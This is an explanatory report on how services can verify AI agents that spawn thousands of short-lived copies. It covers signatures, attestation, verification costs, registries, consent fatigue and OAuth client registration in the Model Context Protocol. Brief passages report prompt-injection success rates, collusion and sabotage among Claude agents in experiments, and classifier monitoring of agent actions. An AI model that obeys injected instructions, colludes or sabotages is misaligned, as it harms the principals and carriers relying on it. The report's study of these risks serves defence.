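# Verifying AI agents that can be copied by the thousand

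## What it means to verify an agent, and how one becomes thousands

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as calling an online service or spending money. When an agent asks a bank, a shop or a public office for something, that organisation has to decide whether to accept the request, and the checks it uses to decide are called agent verification. Banks and websites have run similar checks on people and ordinary programs for decades. Those checks mostly assume that newcomers are few and stay a long time, as when a customer opens an account once and keeps it for years. One customer of a hosted agent product can now run a thousand copies of an agent at once, and all of them may be gone an hour later.

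One response is to identify whoever deployed the copies. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking an agent, or its actions, to a person or company, because the agent itself is not a legal entity. The link would work much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identification and compare it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify their clients. They think the law will also need "thick" identification, which tells one AI agent from another, and that this is hard because AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish.

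### From one instruction to a fleet

Suppose a furniture importer has 400 crates to ship. An employee types one instruction telling the company's agent to find the cheapest carrier for each crate and book it. The agent writes a short program that starts 400 copies of the agent, one for each crate, and the copies begin asking freight carriers for prices.

The *model* is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers that turns text into more text, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The *agent* is the model together with the software that lets it act, such as its tools and its memory. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own instructions, memory and task. Chan and colleagues compare it to a process in an operating system, where one program can run many times on the same computer. The 400 copies are also *sub-agents*, because another instance, rather than a person, started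 them directly. The importer therefore has one model, one agent and 401 instances, and the instances together are its *fleet*.

Instances of the same agent can differ a lot. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, according to mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel*. Vonk (2026) adds in *Dynamic workflows* that a sub-agent started by a program starts with no earlier context and receives only the prompt the program passes to it. The instance for crate 17 might be allowed to spend 2,000 dollars, while the one for crate 18 may only ask for prices. A carrier that has examined one of them therefore knows less about the other than it might assume from their shared name.

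### Why a copy is quick and cheap

New instances share a model that is already loaded in the memory of chips in a data centre, so starting one does not require copying the model. The model handles requests from many customers, and the same chips can process requests from different instances in one batch. Each instance is distinguished by its *context*, the text given to the model before each step: the instructions, the list of tools and the results so far. A small program called the harness sends the context to the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the context and repeats. A new instance needs a new context and another run of the harness. If it has to execute code or edit files, it also needs a *container*, a sealed-off working environment on a server.

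Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company first put everything for one agent into a single container. Every session had to fetch the code repository and boot up before the model could produce any output, even when the task never touched a file. Engineers then moved the harness out of the container and had it request one only when needed. This cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60%, and the wait in the slowest twentieth of cases by more than 90%, though Anthropic gave no starting figure in seconds. According to the Claude Code documentation, when a program launches many matching sub-agents at once, the software holds back all but the first until the first one's response begins, for at most five seconds by default, and then releases the rest together. The delay makes each later copy's first request cost less than the original's, because the copies can reuse the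 stored result of processing the instructions they share with the first.

Hardware still limits how many agents can run at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and that more than half of the runs at that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processing power ran out. Anthropic then gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine, which meant paying for more machines.

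The price of hosting does little to limit how many agents someone runs. *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (Digital Matters, 2026) puts the fee for Claude Managed Agents, the service in which Anthropic runs agents for customers, at eight cents per session hour, plus a charge for the text that every agent reads and writes. The charge for text is the main limit, and for some jobs the extra agents are poor value. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared one agent with a main agent that delegated to sub-agents, on tasks that required building a whole code repository. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost, though it helped more on hard tasks. Parallel agents are better suited to searching for many separate things. When Anthropic tested its own product on 116,000 lines of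 code with 70 planted bugs, a single agent found between 14 and 27 of them per run and a parallel team found 66 (杨, 2026, *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*). Neither result is very relevant to someone who profits from the number of arrivals itself, for instance by claiming the same free trial a thousand times, because those copies don't need to be good at anything difficult.

### How large the teams are

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) described an experiment with a team of 16 agents. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI was already selling larger teams. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January, could direct up to 100 sub-agents, and the April release raised the limit to 300 working simultaneously, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*. Claude Code allowed 16 agents at once and 1,000 over a whole run when mcp.directory described it. 杨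 reports that Claude Managed Agents has offered up to 1,000 in parallel in a single run since October. Also in October, OpenAI began to let some ChatGPT subscribers send one request to several agents, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026) gives no team size.

Some actual uses come near the top of the range of limits. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how one developer used hundreds of agents in parallel to move the software project Bun from one programming language to another in eleven days. In Martin's experiment, published in November, one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The hosting company Cloudflare allows far more agents, tens of millions running concurrently per account, according to its *Limits*. An "agent" there is a small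 addressable unit of program and storage that can spend most of its time waiting for a message, so the figure is the number of separate identities one account can maintain, not the number of models that can run at once. The number of identities may still be the more important one for a service that counts arrivals.

A fleet can start without anyone deciding to launch it. Digital Matters notes that in the newest configuration of Claude Managed Agents, the ability to start a team is on by default and the agent chooses when to use it. A customer can tell the agent to describe its plan and wait for approval, but the software doesn't enforce the wait. Claude Code shows a warning once a run schedules more than 25 agents, but the run continues. Vonk recalls that Anthropic changed the word that triggers such runs from "workflow" to "ultracode" because people were launching fleets by accident when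 they typed the ordinary word.

### Who is involved

The importer is the *principal*, the person or organisation that deploys the agents and answers for them. It does not have to own the computers they run on. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an arrangement in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. The company that runs the agents is the *operator*. The freight carrier, which must decide whether to accept a booking, is the *relying party*. It receives 400 requests from the servers of a well-known technology company, on behalf of an importer it may never have dealt with. The carrier can identify the operator by recognising the servers, but it can't learn from them who will pay.

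The principal and the operator can also be the same party. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which customers run the agents in their own cloud or on their own premises. The carrier then can't even rely on recognizing the agent's servers.

### What "verify" can mean

Writers use "verify" for several different jobs. In one short article, *AI has static identity verification in its crosshairs. Now what?*, Engle uses it for checking the identity of machines, the actions they take and the quality of their output. Engle co-founded a company that sells identity checks, and sales material often blurs these jobs together. Blurring them in a design does harm, because a carrier can do one job very well and assume it has done the others.

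*Identity proofing* establishes which real person or registered organisation someone is, and therefore who is answerable, before anyone issues a credential. The carrier, or a firm it trusts, looks the importer up in the company register and checks that the person applying may act for the importer. Terms vary here too. Chan and colleagues call this step "authentication of an identity", and use "identity binding" for this step plus the link from the identity to an agent.

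Engineers more often use *authentication* in a narrower sense, to mean checking that a request comes from the holder of a known key or credential. A *credential* is a signed statement or a secret that an instance presents to show who it acts for or what it may do. The simplest kind is a password or a long random string, but anyone who reads it can use it.

Public-key signatures avoid sending the secret. The importer's computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to anyone who asks. To sign a message *m*, the computer feeds the message and the private key into a fixed procedure, which produces the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), another number. The carrier runs a matching procedure, Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns either "accept" or "reject". If a single character of the message has changed, the check fails. Computing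 the private key from the public one is impractical, so a valid signature is good evidence that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The signature doesn't show when the message was signed, so an eavesdropper could resend an old one. To prevent this, the carrier can send a fresh random number and require the signed reply to contain it.

A public key is only a number, so the carrier needs a reason to connect it with the importer. A *certificate* is a statement that the key belongs to the importer, signed by an authority whose own public key the carrier already trusts. The importer can then sign a further statement that the holder of a second key, which belongs to the instance for crate 17, may request prices until six o'clock. This is *delegation*, in which a principal passes a limited part of its authority to an instance, which may pass on a smaller part. *Revocation*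 is the cancelling of such a credential before it expires. A private key is data and can easily be copied. If all 400 instances share one, the carrier cannot tell from a valid signature which instance made the request, or whether a thief did.

*Attestation* is a way to check what software is running and where. Typically, a chip or hosting platform computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that the software can't reach. The carrier then compares the fingerprint with a list of versions it accepts. In an honest fleet of 400 instances, every instance produces the same fingerprint, so it can't tell them apart. The fingerprint also doesn't cover instructions that an instance reads after loading.

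*Authorisation* settles what an instance may do. The importer might let its instances book up to a certain sum, and the carrier might refuse any agent's booking for dangerous goods. Setting these limits can take a lot of work. Engle wanted a small agent to read a calendar and meeting transcripts and draft thank-you emails. Setting its permissions took three weeks of work with consultants, and the agent still had far more access than anyone expected.

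Even if the carrier knows the importer, the signature is valid, the software is an approved version and the booking is within the limit, the instance may still book the wrong crate or obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' figures showing that attackers given ten attempts at planting such instructions succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes further problems in experiments with teams of Claude agents, including coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, but notes that very little is known about how agents behave together in realistic settings.

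People who know everything about an agent's identity therefore still have to ask whether it will behave well. Anthropic knew who was behind the 1,000 agents in its Fermat experiment because it had started them itself. It still cut them off from the internet, ran a classifier over every command and file edit before execution, and had a second monitor review everything they did.

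## What it costs to check every instance

Anthropic could watch all 1,000 agents in its Fermat experiment because it controlled the machines they worked on. A freight carrier sees only requests arriving from someone else's servers. It could still treat every instance as a new customer and check each one before accepting a booking. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how long the check takes, and possible checks take from a ten-thousandth of a second to several hours.

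### One firm, 5,000 instances

Suppose one firm starts 5,000 instances at an even pace over ten minutes, and each lives for six minutes. The carrier receives 5,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 8.3 new arrivals a second. The number alive at once follows from Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

number present = arrival rate × time each one stays

At 8.33 new instances per second, each running for 360 seconds, the fleet peaks at 3,000 instances. It reaches that size after six minutes, stays there until the tenth minute, and falls to zero by the sixteenth. Anthropic's hosted service allows 1,000 parallel agents per run, so three simultaneous runs would be enough.

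The carrier can use the same law to calculate how many workers it needs, where a worker is a person or program that handles one check at a time. If a check takes one second, 8.3 checks are in progress at any moment, so the carrier needs about nine workers. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to be round numbers.

| Check | Assumed time per instance | Total for 5,000 instances | In progress at once |
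|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds of processor time | almost none |
| Attestation | 1 second | 83 minutes of machine time | 8.3 |
| Human review | 5 minutes | 417 hours of work | 2,500 |
| Behavioural test | 2 hours | 10,000 hours of testing | all 5,000 |

A check's result also has to come in time to be useful. If an instance runs for six minutes, a five-minute review leaves it one minute to book anything, and a two-hour test ends almost two hours after the instance has stopped.

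### Signatures and attestation

Checking a signature takes about as little time as assumed. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a signed credential that an agent can narrow and pass on to another agent, and reports how long a service needs to check one. The average was 0.049 milliseconds for a program written in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds for one written in Python. Checking the whole fleet once would therefore take about a quarter of a second in Rust or one second in Python. If each instance made 100 requests, the Python program would need about 95 seconds of processor time, spread over sixteen minutes. A credential that had been delegated five times still took less than a millisecond to check. In a trial in which two agents used a live model, all the identity work took up 0.086% of the running time, because the model was so much slower.

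Some designs check more than signatures. The prototype in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) took about 7 milliseconds to check an undelegated credential and about 51 to check one that had been delegated three times. The second figure is roughly a hundred times Prakash's for the same number of delegations. Each delegation adds another signature to verify, another check of permissions and dates, and sometimes a look-up on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Even at 51 milliseconds per check, the carrier would have fewer than one check in progress on average.

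A cryptographic check can also take much less computing time for the carrier than for the firm. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an agent that produces a mathematical proof that its program ran as claimed, which a service can check without running the program again. Checking a proof took 43 to 93 milliseconds, but producing one took 15 to 40 seconds. If every instance in the example produced a proof, the firm would need 21 to 56 hours of machine time, with 125 to 333 proofs in progress at once. At the smallest proof size in the tests, the carrier would receive 3.7 gigabytes of proofs.

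Attestation time depends heavily on the machine. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), attesting a protected virtual machine took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and about 1.1 seconds on a local server, probably because of caching and other differences in configuration. The carrier would need about ten workers at the slower speed and fewer than one at the faster. More detailed checks need not take much longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attesting a single process added only about 1% to the time for attesting the virtual machine and its graphics chip.

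### Human review and behavioural tests

Five minutes was an optimistic estimate for a human review. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on the record of each agent's work, and those in *Counsel* (2026) spent 20 to 30 minutes. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each record, and verification by other researchers brought the total to about two hours. For 5,000 instances, these rates imply 667 to 10,000 hours of work. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that the *TRAIL* procedure costs 38 dollars a record if reviewers earn 20 dollars an hour. At that rate, checking a fleet that exists for sixteen minutes would cost 190,000 dollars.

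Those reviewers were building research datasets and had to find and classify errors in detail. A clerk who only has to decide whether a booking looks normal would be much faster. But even at 30 seconds per booking, the clerk would need 249 colleagues to keep up with 8.3 arrivals a second.

A behavioural test gives an agent trial tasks and records what it does. In the cheapest example, from *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), simulated customers take a chat agent through 108 scenarios in about 12 minutes for 17 cents. A human evaluator would need an estimated 27 hours. Testing all 5,000 instances at that price would cost 850 dollars, but each test would take twice as long as the instance runs.

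More demanding tests take longer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that 68 rounds of a guessing game took between 3.6 and 25.3 hours per model, and that time limited the project more than money did. Some benchmarks are also expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over a set of programming tasks at several hundred dollars for a single agent, and one pass over a harder set at more than 2,200 dollars for the most expensive model. At that price, 5,000 passes would cost more than 11 million dollars.

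The carrier could shorten a test by running its scenarios in parallel on copies of the instance. It would need copies because one instance can't hold 108 separate conversations at once without mixing them in its context. The copies start with the same context as the original, but the original's context changes each time it reads a web page or receives a price. The carrier therefore learns less and less from testing the copies about the instance it is dealing with.

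### AgentDID and the limits of laboratory tests

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines an identity check with a quick test of whether the agent is working. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name whose public key anyone can look up on a blockchain without depending on one company. The agent's creator keeps one private key for changing its blockchain entry and gives the agent another for everyday signing. Issuers then check claims about the agent, such as who made it, which model it uses and how well it does on a benchmark, and sign credentials stating what they found.

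When two agents meet, the checker sends a fresh random number, and the other agent signs it together with its credentials. The checker looks up the public key and verifies the signatures. It also confirms that it trusts the issuers, and that the credentials belong to this agent and have not expired. Next it gives the agent a deadline to summarise a text, get today's date with one tool and compute a fingerprint of the text with another. A correct answer shows that the model and the tools are working. Finally, each side computes a fingerprint of the conversation so far. If the two differ, one agent may have lost part of the exchange, for example because its memory was reset.

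The researchers ran between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at the same time. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, however many pairs were running. Checking identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain. The task took a similar time, mostly waiting for the model, and comparing fingerprints took less than a second. The number of completed checks rose from 0.07 to 3.25 a second as the number of pairs increased.

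With 8.3 arrivals a second, Little's law implies about 113 checks in progress at once, more than twice the largest number tested. At 3.25 checks a second, the carrier would need 26 minutes to check the fleet, ten minutes longer than the fleet exists. The results don't suggest that 3.25 is the maximum, since the rate was still rising almost in a straight line at 50 pairs. But Xu and colleagues set out to ask how to verify millions of agents, and their experiment stopped before the system slowed down, so it doesn't show where the limit is. The times also leave out what may be the slowest part of the design, the benchmarks an issuer is supposed to run before it vouches for an agent's abilities. The prototype's issuer instead fills in a stored template and signs it.

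Other benchmarks have similar gaps. Prakash ran everything except the model on one computer, with no sustained load, no traffic between data centres and no search for cancelled credentials. The tests for *NostrAgent* (2026), another identity design, timed signature checks inside a single program and used six containers for the parts that needed a network. These setups are fine for measuring cryptography, but they leave out most of what would slow down a carrier, such as 5,000 identities whose keys it has never stored, or an outside service that takes ten seconds to respond.

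Arrivals also come in bursts, as when Claude Code releases its held-back sub-agents together, so 8.3 a second is an optimistic assumption. If all 5,000 instances arrived within ten seconds and each attestation took one second, the carrier would need 500 workers. Attackers can add to the load. Prakash warns that a credential containing deliberately complicated rules could use up the checker's processor time, and limits the number of steps for that reason.

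In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that the field has no baseline measurements of what verification costs for large fleets. They are especially concerned about agents that all check one another, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. The 3,000 instances running at once in the example would form about 4.5 million pairs. A single carrier has an easier problem because each instance has to prove itself only to the carrier.

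### What registries would have to store

Some proposals would list every agent in a public registry, where a service could look it up. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype modelled on the domain name system, the directory that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. To register, an agent sends its name, a public key and a description of what it can do. The registry confirms that the applicant controls the relevant internet domain, issues certificates, adds an entry to a tamper-evident log and publishes the agent's details in the directory. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average, and the prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, enough to register the whole fleet in about a quarter of a second.

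The main difficulty with an ordinary registry is therefore that its log keeps growing, not that it is too slow. If the firm started such a fleet every hour, it would add almost 44 million entries a year, of which no more than 3,000 would refer to an instance still running. In Zhang and colleagues' design, search services copy the registry's contents from time to time. A service that did this every ten minutes would often copy an instance's entry only after the instance had stopped.

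A blockchain also makes each entry slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues took 15.37 seconds to register one identifier on a test network, and they estimated that it would cost $0.88 on the real one, based on average prices over the year to November 2025. At that price, registering the fleet would cost $4,400. Anthropic charges eight cents an hour to host an instance, or 0.8 cents for six minutes, so the firm would pay about 110 times as much to register each instance as to host it for that long.

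A registry that accepts anyone is also open to anonymous attacks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops website login standards, discusses open registration of the kind first used by the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Any program can register without naming a person or company that answers for it, so an attacker can send enough registrations to stop the service working and leave no record of who was responsible.

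### Asking a person to approve each request

The carrier could also ask the firm to have an employee approve every booking. South expects this to fail with far fewer than 5,000 instances. In one of the white paper's examples, an analyst tells an advertising agent to move money to whichever adverts attract the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. If each change requires approval, the analyst starts approving without reading, a problem South calls consent fatigue. If each instance in the freight example made one request, there would be 8.3 prompts a second. Even at ten seconds each, handling them would require 83 employees working at once.

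There is now good evidence that people stop reading the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

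The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. But those conditions were the same throughout a session, so they don't easily explain why people became less careful as it went on. If only one in a hundred of the firm's instances asked for approval, a single employee would still face 50 requests in ten minutes.

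South proposes asking people for approval less often. An administrator could set spending and access limits in advance for software to enforce. A user could approve a purpose, such as booking travel to a conference, and let the system work out the permissions. Or the system could allow routine actions and send only unusual ones to a person's phone for approval. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that approval by phone can keep up with agents acting on their own, so the last idea works only if unusual actions are rare.

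Some evidence favours asking users one larger question instead of many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans contain more to disagree with. But broad approval in advance conflicts with the principle of giving each agent only the permissions it needs, as South acknowledges. An instance that only has to compare prices may end up with permission to spend money.

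Software can take over part of the reading. Anthropic replaced most permission requests with a classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study and did not get worse in longer sessions. Automated monitoring can therefore scale further than human attention. It works best for the operator, whose software can access the user's instructions and the files the agent is about to change. The carrier receives only a booking request, and a hijacked instance can send one that looks normal.

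### Checking the firm once

A carrier can verify a signature on every request, but it can't spend minutes of human attention or hours of testing on every instance. It can still inspect a few. It has little reason to keep a permanent record of an instance that lasts six minutes. Slow checks are practical if the carrier applies them to the firm rather than to each instance.

Let *N* be the number of instances and *P* the number of principals behind them. The two approaches cost:

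checking every instance = *N* × cost of a full check of one instance

checking every principal = *P* × cost of a full check of one principal + *N* × cost of a signature check

If a full check of the firm takes 30 minutes, checking one firm with 5,000 instances takes 1,800 seconds plus half a second for the signatures, or 0.36 seconds per instance. A five-minute review of every instance would take 1.5 million seconds, over 800 times as long. At 20 dollars an hour, the carrier would spend about 10 dollars instead of more than 8,000. If the firm started the same fleet every day for a year and the carrier relied on the original check throughout, the time would fall to about a millisecond per instance, plus the time to check the signature.

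Under these assumptions, checking principals takes less time than reviewing instances only if there are more than six instances per principal. If the 5,000 instances belonged to 5,000 different people, the 30-minute checks would take 2,500 hours, six times as long as reviewing every instance. An attacker who can pose as thousands of principals could therefore force the carrier to spend the time it was trying to save.

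The carrier is also paying for different information in each case. A reviewer might notice that an instance is about to book the wrong crate. A check of the firm would not reveal that, but the carrier would learn whom to bill.

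## Choosing what to verify: the instance, the software, the operator or the principal

A carrier can check the agent software or the operator, as well as the firm and the instance. If it worries about a faulty release of the software, it needs to know which version is running. If it only needs someone who can stop misbehaving agents, it can check the operator.

### Four things a carrier can check

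Suppose 40 firms each run 5,000 instances through the same operator, and every instance uses one of two versions of the operator's software. The carrier would deal with 200,000 instances. The last column of the table shows how many slow checks (such as human reviews, company searches or long tests) the carrier would need to cover every instance once.

| What the carrier checks | What a successful check establishes | What remains unknown | Slow checks |
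|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | What this copy did in a test, or is about to do | What it will do once its context changes | 200,000 |
| Software | Who published the agent, or how a given version performs | Who deployed it, and with what instructions | 2 |
| Operator | Which company runs the agents and can stop them | Which customer is behind a request | 1 |
| Principal | Who answers for the agents | Whether a given instance is doing what the principal wanted | 40 |

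Whatever the carrier chooses to verify, it also needs a quick check each time an instance arrives. A test of version 2 helps only if attestation shows that the instance is running version 2, and a company search on the importer helps only if a signature connects the instance to the importer.

Checking the operator is the easiest option and is sometimes enough. A website that only needs to keep out badly run bots might accept everything from a few well-known operators. But if one of the 40 firms starts making false bookings and the operator doesn't reveal which one, the carrier must either tolerate the fraud or refuse all 40. Checking the software has a similar weakness, because an honest importer and a thief can rent the same agent, and attestation will produce the same fingerprint for both.

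### How the Model Context Protocol gave up registering every copy

The Model Context Protocol, whose open registration South criticised, is the clearest real case of a system that started with a record for each copy and later changed its approach. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

In this protocol, the *client* is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop, and the *server* offers a tool, such as access to someone's files. When the tool needs the user's permission, a program called an authorisation server requests it. The exchange follows OAuth, a common standard that lets one application use a person's account at another service without learning the password. The client sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, which displays a page where the user can grant or refuse Claude Desktop access. If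 the user agrees, the authorisation server sends a code to the client's return address. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a credential that it attaches to later requests.

Before any of this can start, the authorisation server needs a name to display and a return address for the code. Developers normally supply both by registering their application with each service in advance, which works if they decide which services it connects to. With the Model Context Protocol, the user decides, often by entering a server's address, and the developers on the two sides may not know of each other. The protocol therefore let clients register themselves when they connected, through Dynamic Client Registration. The client sent its name and return address to an open registration address and received a new identifier.

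The Model Context Protocol developers later described the results on the project's official blog. Each identifier usually belonged to one installed copy of an application, so someone who used Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and then on a Mac created two records. If 10,000 people did this, a service would have 20,000 records for one application. Administrators could find hundreds or thousands of entries for the same program, with no indication of how they were related. The database could grow without limit, and the developers shared South's concern that a stranger could flood it.

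Deleting old records was also difficult, because a service had no safe way to tell a client that its identifier had stopped working. The service would have had to send the user's browser to a return address it could no longer check, and attackers could exploit that to send people to their own sites.

Those copies were installed applications, which can stay on a computer for years, so six-minute sub-agents would cause the same problems much sooner.

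#### One address for the whole application

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed using a web address as the application's identifier. The developer puts a short file at an address on its own website, and every copy of the application presents that address. The authorisation server then does the following:

1. It downloads the file, or uses a copy it saved earlier. Carleton and Parecki recommend keeping a saved copy for at most 24 hours.
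2. It confirms that the identifier inside the file matches the address the file came from.
3. It confirms that the client's return address is on the list in the file.
4. It applies its own policy on which websites to trust.
5. It displays the application's name and asks the user for permission.

The developer maintains one file in place of the 20,000 records in the example. There is no registration database to clean up, and no open address that lets strangers write to one. A service can accept applications from any website or only from a few developers it trusts.

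Trust in the application now depends on who controls the website. An attacker who can't put a file on Anthropic's site can still put one on another site and give the application's name as "Claude Desktop". Carleton and Parecki therefore advise authorisation servers to display the website's name prominently.

This method requires the maker of a desktop program to host the file somewhere, which is a small burden because most already have a website. The more serious problem is that the authorisation server downloads from whatever address a stranger gives it. The address could point to a private administration page inside the service's own network, so the server has to block such addresses before it fetches anything. Carleton and Parecki considered giving every client a certificate instead, but rejected this because all the services would have to agree on an authority to issue the certificates.

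On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Under the current specification, a client should first use any identifier it has already arranged with the service, then the web address, then Dynamic Client Registration, and ask the user for the details only if all of these fail. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove the old method from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, though they may keep it longer.

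#### What the address doesn't prove

The new method doesn't stop one desktop program from posing as another. Many desktop applications receive the authorisation code at an address on the user's computer. A malicious program on that computer can present the real application's web address as its identifier and wait for the code at the same local address. The authorisation server downloads the real application's file, the user approves the real application's name, and the malicious program gets access to the account. Dynamic Client Registration had the same weakness. Building a secret into the application wouldn't help, because an attacker could extract it from any installed copy.

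The developers suggest that the application's maker could log the user in and then sign a short-lived statement for that copy. The authorisation server would check the statement. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker could still pass requests through to the maker's signing service. The developers expect stronger protection if Windows, macOS or Android can attest that a program is genuine, but have left that for future work.

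The web address also doesn't identify the principal, because it leads to whoever published the software. The importer and a thief who use the same application present the same identifier. The case is good evidence against keeping a permanent record of every copy, but weaker evidence for checking principals instead. The protocol's developers switched from identifying each copy to identifying the application, and left the user's identity to a separate login.

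*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) comes closer to checking the principal. The draft deals with operators that host many agents for each customer. The employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials for it at outside services, so in practice the company uses one credential for all its agents, and the service can't tell which agent did what. Carleton proposes that an administrator at the company tell the service, once, to trust statements that the operator signs with keys reserved for that company. The service then accepts new agents without registration, as long as each presents a valid statement.

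Each agent still has its own permanent identifier for the service's logs. The operator also has to keep a separate signing identity for each customer, because otherwise every service would have to tell the customers apart by reading the details of each statement. The draft is exploratory, with many sections still blank, and Carleton, who works at Anthropic, doesn't present it as Anthropic's position. It also assumes that the customer company already has an administrator at the service, so it leaves open how the service found out who the company was.

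### Google's shared identities

Large companies have long treated copies of a program as a group. Google began developing a system for this in 2007. By December 2017, when Google described the system in *Application Layer Transport Security*, programs in its data centres were making on the order of ten billion calls to one another every second.

Google attached identity to the service, whatever machine it was running on, whereas a server on the ordinary web proves that it owns a particular name. If engineers start another thousand copies of a front-end service, or move one copy to a different machine, the back-end service recognises all of them as the front end and applies the same permissions. A development version has a separate identity, so production services can refuse it. A central controller starts a copy and gives it a certificate only after checking that whoever requested it may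 run programs under that identity. Copies with the same identity in the same part of a data centre share a secret for resuming earlier connections.

Google could do this safely partly because it controlled the machines, the certificates and the logs, so its engineers could find a copy that misbehaved. A freight carrier does not have that control. The copies of Google's front-end service also ran the same code for the same purpose, so it seldom mattered which one handled a request. It is much less clear that copies of an agent are interchangeable in this way.

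### Are copies of an agent interchangeable?

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, also gives all copies of a program one identity by default. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from the software company Solo.io, accepts this for ordinary programs but argues that it is a mistake for agents. An agent's behavior depends on its prompt, its memory, the documents it has retrieved and randomness in the model's output, so two copies of the same code may behave very differently.

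In a post, Solo.io imagines four copies of a trading agent, one of which starts buying cryptocurrency at three in the morning. The trades are within its permissions and its credentials are valid, but the other three copies are doing something else. If all four share one identity, auditors can tell that "the trading agent" bought the currency but not which copy did, so they don't know whose instructions and memory to examine. Solo.io proposes adding a number to each copy's identity.

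Solo.io sells software in this area and its trading agent is invented, but the argument also applies to Claude Code's sub-agents, which can already differ in this way. It is a good reason to label every copy, but not to give each one its own background check or rules. The post ends with the question of how anyone could write rules for identities that are created while the system is running.

*What 'is' Agent Identity?*, a later post from the same company, answers that question by separating two uses of an identity. The company writes its rules for a class of agents and records each action against an instance. An instance can have fewer permissions than its class but never more:

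permissions of an instance = permissions of its class ∩ permissions the user delegated for this session

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. Suppose the importer's freight agent may ask for prices and make bookings, but an employee allows the instance for crate 18 only to ask for prices. That instance can't book anything. It also can't rent a warehouse, even if the employee tries to allow it, because the class has no such permission. The importer therefore needs only one set of rules for all 5,000 instances, and can still find out which one made a bad booking.

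The identity of the machine or container is a poor substitute for such a label. To save resources, some systems keep a pool of containers ready and put each agent into whichever one is free. When the agent pauses, the system saves its state and gives the container to another agent. A log of containers then shows only where the work happened. Amazon's AgentCore avoids this by letting an agent keep one identity when its container changes.

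Other engineers doubt that agents need a new kind of identity. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) drafted a scheme that builds on existing standards. The draft, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs an identifier and credentials. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, the drafters reason that the necessary standards already work at very large scale but that there is no agreed way to combine them. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and is developing it, but it is not yet a standard.

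The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carleton points out that the same draft warns against a single credential shared by all of an installation's agents, and Solo.io thinks existing standards can accommodate an instance number. Neither side defends a fleet of indistinguishable copies or proposes investigating each copy before it starts work.

### Thin and thick identity

Solo.io wants to know which copy acted so that auditors can investigate. Arbel and colleagues want to tell AI agents apart so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They support thin identification, which ties an action to a person or company, but they expect that it will fail to deter many harms.

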